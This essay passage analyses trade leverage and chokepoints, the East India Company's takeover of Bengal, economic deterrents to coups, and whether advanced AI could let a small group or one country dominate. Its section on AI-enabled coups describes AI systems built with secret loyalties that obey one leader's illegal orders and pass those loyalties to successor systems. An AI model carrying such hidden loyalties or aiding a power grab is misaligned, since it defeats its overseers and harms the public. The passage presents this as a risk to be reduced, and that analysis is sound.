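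American export controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy at home. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, which made its best chips, and Huawei's phone business collapsed. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC. The chip was some years behind TSMC's best, and SMIC still needed imported machines to make it, but Washington had expected the controls to hold China back for longer.

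In 2025, after the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. They preferred to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, even if that meant slower computers in the meantime. This suggests that the government expected the supply to stop again, because it would have accepted the H20 if it had only wanted the best chips.

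How long a chokepoint lasts depends on how hard it is to copy. Akimitsu measures concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, an index Hirschman introduced in his 1945 book. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American regulators treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Input | Index |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |
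| Gallium production | about 9,800 |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu finds that refining is more concentrated than reserves for every mineral with reported reserves. China's position therefore comes from decades of building refineries, and other countries can build them too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department took a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that cheap Chinese exports could not put it out of business. Refining relies mostly on known chemistry, though much of the practical skill is now in China. By contrast, ASML and its suppliers took decades to develop the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States may therefore gain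 an advantage in this contest over time, provided it keeps paying for refineries that make no money in peacetime.

As each side becomes less dependent on the other, the other loses some of its leverage. If China replaced its foreign chip suppliers while American factories still needed Chinese magnets, Beijing could make threats that Washington could not match. An American government that saw this coming might tighten its controls while they could still hurt China. This would be a form of the commitment problem that Fearon described. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that either power will become that independent. They expect even the leaders in AI to keep needing outside resources and partners, and recommend managing dependence rather than trying to escape it.

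Henry Farrell argued in October 2026 that everyone is less secure when countries widely use chokepoints against each other. Clayton and colleagues' model supports him on the economic losses, and Mayer and colleagues' fragmentation paradox adds a risk of war, because countries that need each other less have less to lose by fighting. Farrell's argument is weaker for countries that others were already coercing. Japan, for example, gave up little efficiency by financing an Australian mine, and it became harder to threaten.

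### How the East India Company came to rule Bengal

States that use trade to coerce weaker ones normally leave them with their own governments. In eighteenth-century Bengal, however, a foreign trading company became the government.

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, bought cotton cloth and silk in Bengal and paid for them mostly in silver. At first the Company was the more dependent side. The nawab, who ruled the province in the name of the Mughal emperor, could close its trading posts and did so when the Company displeased him. In 1717 the emperor let the Company trade in Bengal free of customs duties for a small yearly payment. Its employees also used the exemption for their private trade, which deprived the nawab of revenue and put Indian merchants at a disadvantage.

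In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab of Bengal, demanded that the East India Company stop strengthening its fort at Calcutta, and he captured the town when it refused. The Company sent troops from Madras under Robert Clive. Clive made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and with the Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, who had their own quarrel with the nawab and profited from European silver. At Plassey in June 1757 Clive's 3,000 men faced an army perhaps fifteen times as large, but most of it stood aside. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company and its officers enormous sums.

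The Company gained further power in Bengal through the same combination of trade privileges and force. When Mir Jafar fell behind with his payments, the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim, who gave it the tax revenue of three districts. In 1763 Mir Qasim abolished customs duties for everyone so that Indian merchants could compete on equal terms. The Company's council in Calcutta treated this as an attack on its privileges and went to war. The Company defeated him and his allies at Buxar in 1764, and the following year the emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

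From then on the Company largely stopped sending silver to Bengal. It bought cloth for export with taxes it collected from Bengalis, and its agents could force weavers to work for it at low prices. When famine killed at least a million people in 1769 and 1770, the Company kept collecting most of the tax.

The East India Company took control of Bengal even though both sides had an interest in the trade between them. The Company depended on Bengal's cloth and feared that an independent nawab might interrupt or tax the supply, which gave it a motive to take control, much as Copeland's theory predicts. Trade also gave it a fort, a port, a treasury and friends among the local bankers. It still needed an army, as well as commanders and financiers in Bengal who expected to do better under a different ruler. If those people had stayed loyal to the nawab, Clive would probably have lost at Plassey.

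### Threats that run in one direction

In the example of the large and small countries, the large one would lose 3 from a break in trade and the small one would lose 10. The small country can't win much by threatening a break, but the possible loss of 3 still gives the large one a reason to keep its demands modest. Suppose the large country learns to make everything it used to import from the small one, and finds other buyers for its exports. Its loss falls to zero, and the small country can no longer threaten it with a break. If the large country also gains control of the suppliers and customers the small one would have turned to, the small country's loss might rise from 10 to 25. It would then have to accept demands worth up to 25.

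The United States and China stopped short of that in 2025 because each could still force factories in the other to close. Most countries acting alone can do nothing comparable to either power, though a group of them might if its members stayed united. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, control inputs that the United States and China need, but they rely on American protection, so it is hard for them to use those inputs against the United States.

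However lopsided the trade, a country that can still refuse a demand will do so if accepting would hurt it more than refusing. Two cases fit this: Ritschl finds that Germany took little until its armies arrived, and the Company paid for its cloth in Bengal with silver until it had the power to tax. Trade can let a state dominate its partners on particular matters, but the state can take much more than they gain from the trade only if it can stop them from leaving.

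## Whether trade restrains coups

Mir Jafar became nawab of Bengal after standing aside at Plassey, while the province's weavers and taxpayers bore most of the burden of East India Company rule. People who plan a coup, an illegal seizure of a state's government by a group within that state, can likewise expect to gain if they succeed, while others bear most of the burden.

### The plotters' gain and the country's loss

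Suppose a country produces 100 a year and a group of senior officers receives 1 per cent of it, or 1. They seize power, foreign customers and investors leave, and output falls to 70. But the officers now control the budget, the mines and the customs posts, and their share rises to 10 per cent, or 7. They gain 6 a year even though the country's output has fallen by 30.

The loss of output alone would deter these officers only if output fell below 10, because their tenth would then be less than the 1 they started with. In general, if a group's share rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, a coup makes the group poorer only if the fraction of output lost is greater than 1 − *s*₀/*s*₁.

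| Share before the coup | Share after the coup | Fall in output needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 8% | 10% | 20% |

By this reasoning, an army that already owns a large part of the economy should be more cautious about staging a coup than one that lives on its pay. But owning more also gives it more to protect from a hostile government. Egypt's army had business interests ranging from farming to tourism when it overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013.

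Coups rarely cause losses on the scale the table requires. The economist Erik Meyersson found that a successful coup in a democracy typically cut growth in income per head by 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to the Financial Times article *Coups becoming rarer, but exact a high price* (2012). A country that would otherwise have grown by 3 per cent a year would end the decade 9 to 12 per cent poorer than without the coup. Chile lost more at first. *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* (Chacha and Powell, 2016) reports that its output per head fell 26 per cent, from about $6,500 in 1972 to about $4,800 in 1975, though the economic crisis before the 1973 coup may have caused part of the drop. Despite the drop, General Augusto Pinochet stayed in power until 1990.

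Plotters must also consider what happens if they fail. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, write the expected value of an attempt as

*p* · B + (1 − *p*) · C

where *p* is the chance of success, B is what the plotters get if they succeed, and C is what they get if they fail. In the example, B is 7. If the officers count prison or execution as −5, the attempt is worth 12*p* − 5, which is more than the 1 they already have only if *p* is above 50 per cent. Had the coup done no economic damage, B would have been 10 and a chance of 40 per cent would have been enough. Losing nearly a third of national output therefore deters only those plotters who put their chances between 40 and 50 per cent.

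A smaller loss can deter a coup more if it falls on the plotters themselves. Suppose 5 of the 7 that the officers stand to gain would come from foreign aid and mining royalties. If foreign partners cut those off, the country loses only another 5, but the officers' gain falls to 2, and they would need a chance of success above 86 per cent to make the coup worthwhile.

### How outsiders and businesses could stop a coup

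A new government needs money at once to pay its soldiers. Foreign governments can suspend aid and freeze the country's reserves abroad, either of which can hurt within weeks. They can also refuse to recognise the new rulers, which leaves banks unsure who may withdraw the state's money and oil buyers unsure whom to pay.

Investors may do similar damage without any government asking them to. If they sell the currency, imports become more expensive and soldiers' wages buy less. Côte d'Ivoire had been stable before its 1999 coup, and its output per head fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000. Local exporters and bankers who depend on foreign customers also have a reason to oppose a coup, and they can refuse the new rulers credit or fund their rivals.

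These reactions probably matter most in the first days, when they can still change *p*. Gassebner and colleagues describe a coup as a coordination problem, in which each plotter has to believe the others will take part and the rest of the elite will accept the result. An officer who expects foreign banks to cut off the new government within a week has a reason not to join, and each officer who doesn't join makes the coup less likely to succeed.

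Economic pressure from abroad can also make coups more likely. Gassebner and colleagues cite research by Casper, which found that countries under International Monetary Fund conditions face a greater risk of a coup because the government can no longer afford to keep its supporters loyal.

### What the evidence across countries shows

Chacha and Powell found that between 1952 and 2007, coups were less likely in countries with more trade and foreign investment. They argue that these countries and their foreign partners have more to lose from disorder. But investors avoid countries where they expect a coup, which would produce the same correlation. Income from trade might also prevent coups by letting a ruler buy off his rivals, in which case trade protects dictators as well as elected governments.

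Gassebner and colleagues tested how much results like these depend on the choice of control variables. They took 66 proposed causes of coups and ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of them, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Most of the proposed causes were not consistently linked to coups. They single out slow economic growth, previous coups and other political violence as especially conducive to coups. If trade speeds up growth, it may lower the risk indirectly. Sanctions that keep a country poor after a coup could likewise help bring about another.

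Chacha and Powell later studied what soldiers do once they have power. They examined successful coups in authoritarian states between 1950 and 2010 and recorded whether each country was a democracy three years later. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of trade raised the probability of democracy from 9 to 45 per cent. They argue that officers manage a complex economy poorly, and that those in trading countries hand over power to restore confidence.

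An effect that large deserves some suspicion. Chacha and Powell measure trade by its total value, not as a share of output, and they control for income per head but not for population. A big country can score high on this measure without depending much on trade. Thailand also fits their argument badly. Its exports were worth about two thirds of its output when the army seized power in May 2014. Factory output fell and investors pulled money out of the stock market, but the coup's leader, Prayut Chan-o-cha, remained prime minister until 2023.

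Evidence on foreign reactions to coups more clearly suggests restraint. Chacha and Powell cite Souaré, who argues that the African Union's penalties have shortened the rule of governments that took power in coups. They also cite Marinov and Goemans, who found that since the Cold War ended, countries dependent on aid have been significantly more likely to hold elections within five years of a coup. But an election does not always remove the people who staged the coup. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who overthrew Morsi, won Egypt's presidential election the following year.

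### New partners after a coup

Egypt's new rulers in 2013 had little to fear from abroad. American law bars most aid to a government installed by a military coup against an elected leader. The Obama administration declined to say whether a coup had taken place, though it held back some weapons until 2015. Within days of the takeover, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait had promised Egypt $12 billion.

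Soldiers in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, faced harsher penalties. They seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in 2023. When Mali's junta proposed to delay elections for several years, the West African bloc ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali in January 2022. It also stopped most trade and froze the government's money at the regional central bank. Mali missed payments on its debt. In July ECOWAS lifted the sanctions in return for a promise of elections in early 2024. The junta later postponed the elections, and in 2025 its leader, Assimi Goïta, took a renewable five-year term as president.

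ECOWAS was harsher with Niger. It closed borders, stopped financial transactions and threatened to invade. Nigeria cut off electricity exports that had met about 70 per cent of Niger's needs, and Western governments suspended aid. The junta reduced its 2023 budget by 40 per cent but did not restore the elected president. ECOWAS dropped most of the sanctions in February 2024.

Other suppliers replaced part of what the juntas had lost. Mali brought in fighters from Russia's Wagner Group at the end of 2021, and French troops left the following year. Burkina Faso and Niger also sought military help from Russia, and all three countries acquired Turkish drones. In 2024 China's state oil company advanced Niger $400 million against future oil deliveries. Closed land borders did little to stop the sale of gold, Mali's main export, because it is easy to move by air and some buyers check little about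 its origin.

This is the cushion from third countries that Martin and colleagues describe, but here it protected the juntas more than the people they ruled. Russian fighters and Turkish drones helped the juntas survive, while jihadist groups continued to gain ground and households went without electricity. The sanctions were also expensive for the countries that imposed them, since Mali was Senegal's largest export customer. Such cases are a biased test of deterrence because they exclude officers who decided against a coup for fear of sanctions. But they show that cutting a junta's trade with its neighbours may not be enough to remove it once it controls the capital.

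### When foreign businesses gain from a coup

Foreign companies sometimes want a government to fall. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to overthrow several governments that had taken property from foreign firms. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) examines five of these operations, in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. It uses declassified documents to identify 22 secret events that changed the chance of a coup, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel one. It then compares the share prices of the companies that had lost property with the prices that movements in the wider market would predict.

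In the four days starting when a coup was authorized, shares in the sampled companies typically gained about 1.6 per cent more than predicted. These companies had lost about 18 per cent of their assets on average, and a company that had lost all its assets would have gained 9.4 per cent more than predicted. Prices fell when officials cancelled a plan. When Dube and colleagues repeated the test with dates up to 40 days earlier or later, the effect disappeared.

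| Country | Four-day gain for a company that had lost everything |
|---|---|
| Congo | 22.7% |
| Guatemala | 16.5% |
| Iran | 7.4% |
| Chile | Small and not statistically significant |
| Cuba | Almost none |

Dube and colleagues suggest that American hostility to Cuba was too public for a secret decision to be news, or that traders doubted the plans would work. In the other cases, someone who knew of the secret decisions was apparently buying shares or tipping off people who bought them. Companies had good reason to expect a profit, because when a coup succeeded, the new government always returned their property.

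Companies had plenty of contact with the coup planners, although the share prices do not show that companies caused the coups. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the operation in Guatemala, had been a director of United Fruit, which had lost its land there. The telecommunications company ITT offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow Chile's president, Salvador Allende. These companies had already lost their property, so they had much less to fear from a coup than a foreign company with a working mine and a reliable contract would.

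A foreign government that helps a ruler take or keep power may also help its own firms sell more goods to that country. *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) studied 166 countries between 1947 and 1989. In 51 of them, the CIA installed or covertly supported at least one leader. In years with such a leader, a country's imports from the United States were about 30 per cent higher than in its other years. Its total imports did not change, so American goods had replaced goods from elsewhere. Its exports to the United States did not change either.

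The increase was largest in products that the United States was relatively bad at making. Cheaper or easier trade can't readily explain this, because it should have helped America's most competitive industries. The increase was close to zero where the government was a small part of the economy, which suggests that the state made the new purchases. American aid and loans could account for at most 16 per cent of the increase. On this evidence, rulers repaid their foreign patron with public money, and their countries probably got worse value for that money.

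Berger and colleagues counted support for sitting leaders as well as coups, though they found similar effects for both. Ćorić (2016), in *CIA Interventions, Tariff Changes, and Trade During the Cold War*, confirmed most of their results with different data but found that the rise in imports could have another explanation. Judging by the title, that explanation is tariff changes, which Berger and colleagues had considered and found unimportant. Either way, a trading partner can do better after a coup than before it, and plotters who know this may count on the partner's help.

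### Coups that need fewer people

Even a coup with foreign backing needs people at home to carry it out. Some soldiers must seize the airport and the broadcaster, others must decide not to resist, and officials must come to work the next morning. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse.

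"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A few people at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into their systems, which armies and ministries might then adopt without knowing about it. If those systems helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons. These risks could become serious before an army had automated most of its forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

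The argument holds only if AI systems can do this work reliably and institutions deploy them without adequate checks. Davidson and colleagues think companies and governments can reduce the risk, for example by building systems that refuse to help with a coup, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest ones. Defenders could also use AI to detect a plot.

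Replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems would increase both the plotters' gain from a coup and their chance of success. Suppose the officers who took 10 per cent of output also had to spend 30 per cent on the soldiers and officials who kept them in power. If AI systems did the same work for 5 per cent, the officers could keep 35 per cent. With output at 70, they would get 24.5 instead of 7, and output would have to fall by 97 per cent to wipe out their gain from the coup. They would also be more likely to succeed, because they would have fewer people to recruit and fewer who could betray them.

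### Which restraints would remain

The threat to withdraw aid would have little effect in the United States or China, where a coup of this kind seems most likely to start. Sanctions could still hurt a group that seized power in Washington, because it would need chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, and foreign governments could withhold both. But chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, so the shortage might come only after the group had secured its position. If the group expected to outgrow the rest of the world, it might even choose to restrict trade itself.

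Foreign governments might also hesitate to impose sanctions on a country that supplied their own economies with AI. In the essay *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) compares the power to withhold AI to a labour strike against a whole country. A firm that had replaced its staff with AI would stop working if the supplier cut it off. The same threat would weaken business opposition at home, because exporters and banks that relied on AI from the group seizing power could not safely finance its rivals.

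After a coup, investors could still sell their shares and the currency, but they could not move data centres and power stations abroad. The AI model is easier to move because it is a file that an employee could copy, and a copy in foreign hands would reduce the new rulers' advantage. Foreign governments could deny the new rulers access to the state's foreign assets by refusing to recognise them, but this would matter less the more the rulers earned from machines they controlled at home.

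The most durable restraint from trade therefore seems to be the group's need for foreign inputs that it could not quickly replace. This restraint would work best if other governments had agreed beforehand to withhold those inputs. At home, the group would still need people to do work that AI systems and robots could not, such as repairing power lines. These workers could strike, but as their number shrank, the group would find it easier to pay or coerce them.

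### Losing democracy without a coup

Carvalho worries more about a gradual route to the same result, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic. He starts with how a country's rich depend on its workers. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites accepted wider voting rights and paid for schools and welfare partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. If AI and robots did the work, a strike would threaten very little, and automated surveillance would make protest easier to suppress.

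The state could also lose the means to resist. As people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall while more of them needed support, and the government would have to negotiate with AI companies for money. These companies could also buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and the businesses that used their systems. In Carvalho's most extreme case, a rich family converts its car factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household. The family no longer buys or sells much, so the state has few transactions to tax, and the family has little reason to care whether anyone else is healthy or educated.

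Companies could concentrate more power if advanced AI remains expensive. Carvalho thought the release of the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 had made it more likely that the industry would be spread among many firms. If many firms and countries can run equally good systems, no supplier can coerce them by cutting off access. But he thinks cheap AI would not restore workers' bargaining power, because every employer could do without workers.

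He assumes that the rich would act together and that voters would not use their power while they still had it. He is also quick to conclude that people whose work is not needed would be given nothing. Kuwait and Qatar earn most of their public revenue from oil and gas and need little of their citizens' labour to produce it, yet they pay those citizens generously, partly to keep them loyal. Ruling families keep most of the power in both countries, so their example is more reassuring about welfare than about democracy. Rulers with automated police would also have less need to buy loyalty.

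Carvalho proposes stronger competition policy to limit economic control, some legislators chosen by lot, and national AI systems for advanced countries outside the United States. These measures would have to come early, because the usual foreign penalties for a coup depend on an event that other governments can recognise. A company that buys its suppliers, wins tax concessions and finances friendly politicians may never break a law, so its foreign partners would have no obvious moment to stop trading with it.

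## Whether AI could make one country self-sufficient and dominant

A country that could make everything it needed at home would have little to fear from losing its foreign suppliers. No rich country can do this today, partly because none has enough workers and skills to do every job itself. Advanced AI might remove that limit. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could grow until it produced nearly all of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his answer speculative.

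### Growth that speeds up as output rises

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do practically all human work, which he and many others call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A government cannot quickly add human workers, but it could buy more robots and chips. The extra output would pay for still more of them, which would raise output again, so the growth rate would climb. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

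He represents this kind of growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Y₀ is output at the start and *t* is the number of years since then. In this equation, the growth rate is always *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose *k* is 0.001, and two blocs that do not trade with each other start with outputs of 60 and 40. At first the larger grows at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent. After 15 years the larger produces 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600, and the smaller 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100.

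| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output before the end of year 17, so it can only describe a period before shortages of energy or materials slow growth. Dominance would not require growth that extreme. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead of it. If both later reached a stage where output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much as the other country.

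### What happens when countries trade

In the example, each bloc's growth depends only on its own output. Davidson argues that if the blocs traded extensively, growth would depend on their combined output and both would grow at the same rate. With the same *k*, a joint economy of 100 would reach 1,000 after nine years. The larger bloc would reach 600 six years earlier than it would alone, but its share would still be 60 per cent. The leading bloc would therefore keep trading if it wanted to be rich, and would have a reason to stop only if it wanted to dominate.

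A country with less than half of world output could not dominate even by withdrawing from trade. The United States produces about a quarter. If it stopped trading while other countries continued to trade among themselves, then on a scale where current world output is 100, its output would be 33 after ten years and theirs would be 300. Its share would fall from 25 to 10 per cent.

Davidson thinks AI could lift the leading country above half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent, and he calculates that a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States 72 per cent, or China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain took four centuries and never came close to outproducing the rest of the world combined. A bloc of allies might start above half. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain,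 Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would fall below half if Australia alone left.

Another objection is that growth requires many different goods, such as roads, robots, solar panels and chipmaking machines, and no country makes all of them. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a leading country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy were doubling every year, it would recover in under two years. It might not need to stop trading at all. Other countries would know they would fall behind if trade stopped, so the leader could demand terms that let it pull ahead while trade continued. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a time but never fell.

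This reply is much stronger late in the process than early. If the larger bloc in the example fell from 60 to 20 in the first year, its growth rate would fall from 6 to 2 per cent, and under the equation it would take 33 years to return to 60. If it waited until it was producing 600, it would recover from the same threefold cut in a little over three years. The reply also depends on a break reducing everyone's output by the same proportion. If the leader's output fell to a third while the others' only halved, a lead of 60 to 40 would become 20 each. Suppliers that wanted to use their leverage over the leader would therefore do best to use it early.

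The members of a dominant bloc might also worry about which of them would be left behind next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no bloc forms. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single government could stop its regions from breaking away. The worry seems more serious for a bloc that needs every member to stay above half of the economy.

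### How fast technology would spread

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology by sale, copying or theft. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with more computing. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign customers can also train their own models on an American model's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

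Companies in the leading country would also want to sell AI labour abroad, because it is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots with German machines. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies' most profitable sales, and Chinese companies might win those customers.

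He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make the effort.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thought Davidson gave too much weight to the diffusion of technology between countries, because people copy and spy at a human pace. If AI made one country's research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also be harder to steal, because AI systems would hold them instead of thousands of employees. Kokotajlo believed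 that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a lead of a few years, or perhaps only months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too, since an engineer who copies starts with more clues than one who invents. That works only if the copiers have good AI of their own, so he and Kokotajlo were disagreeing about how far behind everyone else would be. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be enormous while AI was rapidly improving itself. But he expected that improvement to slow eventually, and other countries to reach roughly the same level years before robots had rebuilt the physical economy. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry by then.

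China's record shows how much a country behind the frontier can achieve when research moves at a human pace. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese organisations received nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents in 2024–25 and now employ about 37 per cent of the top AI researchers, compared with 32 per cent at American organisations. But patent counts are a weak measure of quality, and Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that staying just behind the frontier is getting harder as the cost of computing rises. Neither China's record nor Leicht's argument settles what would happen if research ran a hundred times faster.

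Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, examines when a lead outlasts diffusion. The model has a leader and a follower, with one gap in the quality of their AI and another in how widely they use it. Copying shrinks both gaps. But better AI gets more use, and use produces experience that improves the AI, so each gap also widens the other. In the simplest case, where neither gap feeds itself, the lead grows when

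β · ρ > *a* · *b*

where *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, β is how strongly use improves quality, and ρ is how strongly quality increases use. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.1 the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades away. With both at 0.3 it is 0.09, and the lead grows even though the technology keeps leaking.

Across thousands of simulations, the follower caught up in about a fifth. The leader became a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long its head start lasted and how quickly capital moved. These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The quality gap can either shrink or reinforce itself in the model, and the chosen range makes it reinforce itself in about five eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96 per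 cent of the hundredfold gaps. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, so it cannot show whether suppliers could hold the leader back by refusing to sell.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, since it would be better coordinated than a country. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and would have to build more machinery than everyone else owned before rivals caught up. If it started with $1 trillion of machines and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. He thinks this unlikely because he expects machinery to take about a year to double at first, though he later came to find it more plausible.

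### How automation weakens the reasons to trade

Trade could stop restraining a country long before that country's economy outgrew any other. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel. Governments come to see their trading partners as expendable and assume that their partners see them the same way. They prepare for war, and each country's preparations alarm the others. The scenario is one of several in the paper that show how AI could lead to human extinction, and the paper does not present it as inevitable.

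The coal and wheat example shows how the first step might work, with automation in one country making dependence on trade almost entirely one-sided. Country A, with 100 workers, lost an eleventh of its wheat when war stopped its trade with Country B. Suppose robots now give A the equivalent of 1,000 workers, while B still has 100 people. A can produce 2,000 tonnes of each good without trade, and it would still gain 20 tonnes of wheat from the same trade, buying B's 80 tonnes of coal for 60 tonnes of wheat. If war stopped that trade, A would lose only 1 per cent of its wheat, while B would still lose a sixth of everything it consumes.

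Countries trade partly because their wages and skills differ, and robots that worked equally well anywhere would reduce those differences. Comparative advantage would still exist, because a robot digging coal can't grow wheat at the same time. But the remaining trade would depend more on geography, such as where ore is found.

Some governments might cut trade further by choice. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) points out that production needing little human labour could move easily to whichever country taxed or regulated it least. Governments that wanted to keep control of it might set targets for how much of their strategic supplies they make at home.

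The leading AI country may come out slightly ahead when trade shrinks. In a model from *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), moderate barriers between two countries made the one with more AI capital 0.08 per cent better off, mainly because its exports rose in price relative to its imports. When the two countries were alike, each lost 0.42 per cent. That gain is too small to motivate a country to break up the world economy, but it means an AI leader might have no economic interest in defending open trade.

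### What a leader would still need from others

Measured by value, the two leading AI powers already import little. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) puts imports at 15.6 per cent of output for the United States and 17.5 per cent for China, among the lowest figures in the world. Sudan's is the lowest, at 1.1 per cent, so a low figure is little evidence that a country can support itself. The rare earths that gave China its leverage in 2025 were also among the smallest American imports by value.

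*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds that only the United States and China can produce frontier models, and that even they rely on foreign chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that finding a substitute for a foreign chip may not be enough, because engineers may have to rewrite their software and learn to use the new chip.

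AI might quickly design a replacement for a foreign machine, but somebody would still have to build it. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Robots could shorten these times, but existing factories, most of them outside the United States, would have to build the first large fleets. Davidson thinks even a very capable AI would need many months to reproduce what ASML can do, because the company keeps its secrets on machines with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. ASML could also wait and sell to whoever was in second place. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy the company, bribe its staff or outbid it for its own suppliers.

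Companies would also need time to adopt AI. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* models a leading economy that takes 15 years to automate fully, a central guess halfway between optimistic and pessimistic predictions. Until then, the leading economy would still rely on people for some work, including people abroad.

Most of these obstacles would only delay self-sufficiency. A lack of minerals would last longer, because AI cannot create gallium or cobalt deposits in a country that has none. Cheap robots could still make it worthwhile to mine poor deposits or recycle scrap. Davidson also considers resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that used a temporary lead to take over the energy and materials of the solar system could make that lead permanent. He leaves open whether a country could capture a larger share of these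 resources than its share of world output.

### Countries without frontier AI

In this future, nearly every country would buy its AI from the leading countries. Leicht thinks countries that build no frontier AI risk ending up on a "permanent periphery". They would keep getting richer at roughly today's pace, but they would have less and less that the leading countries wanted to buy, and so would have no say in what those countries did.

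In 2026, foreign users learned that they were not guaranteed access to the best AI models. When Anthropic announced a limited release of Claude Mythos 5 in April, the first list of approved users included no foreign firm or government, and Washington objected when the company proposed to widen it. Later, in a dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration used its export-control powers and effectively cut off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5, then the leading model. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a reason to keep foreign customers. But *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that a government directive in June 2026 showed that Washington can override that interest.

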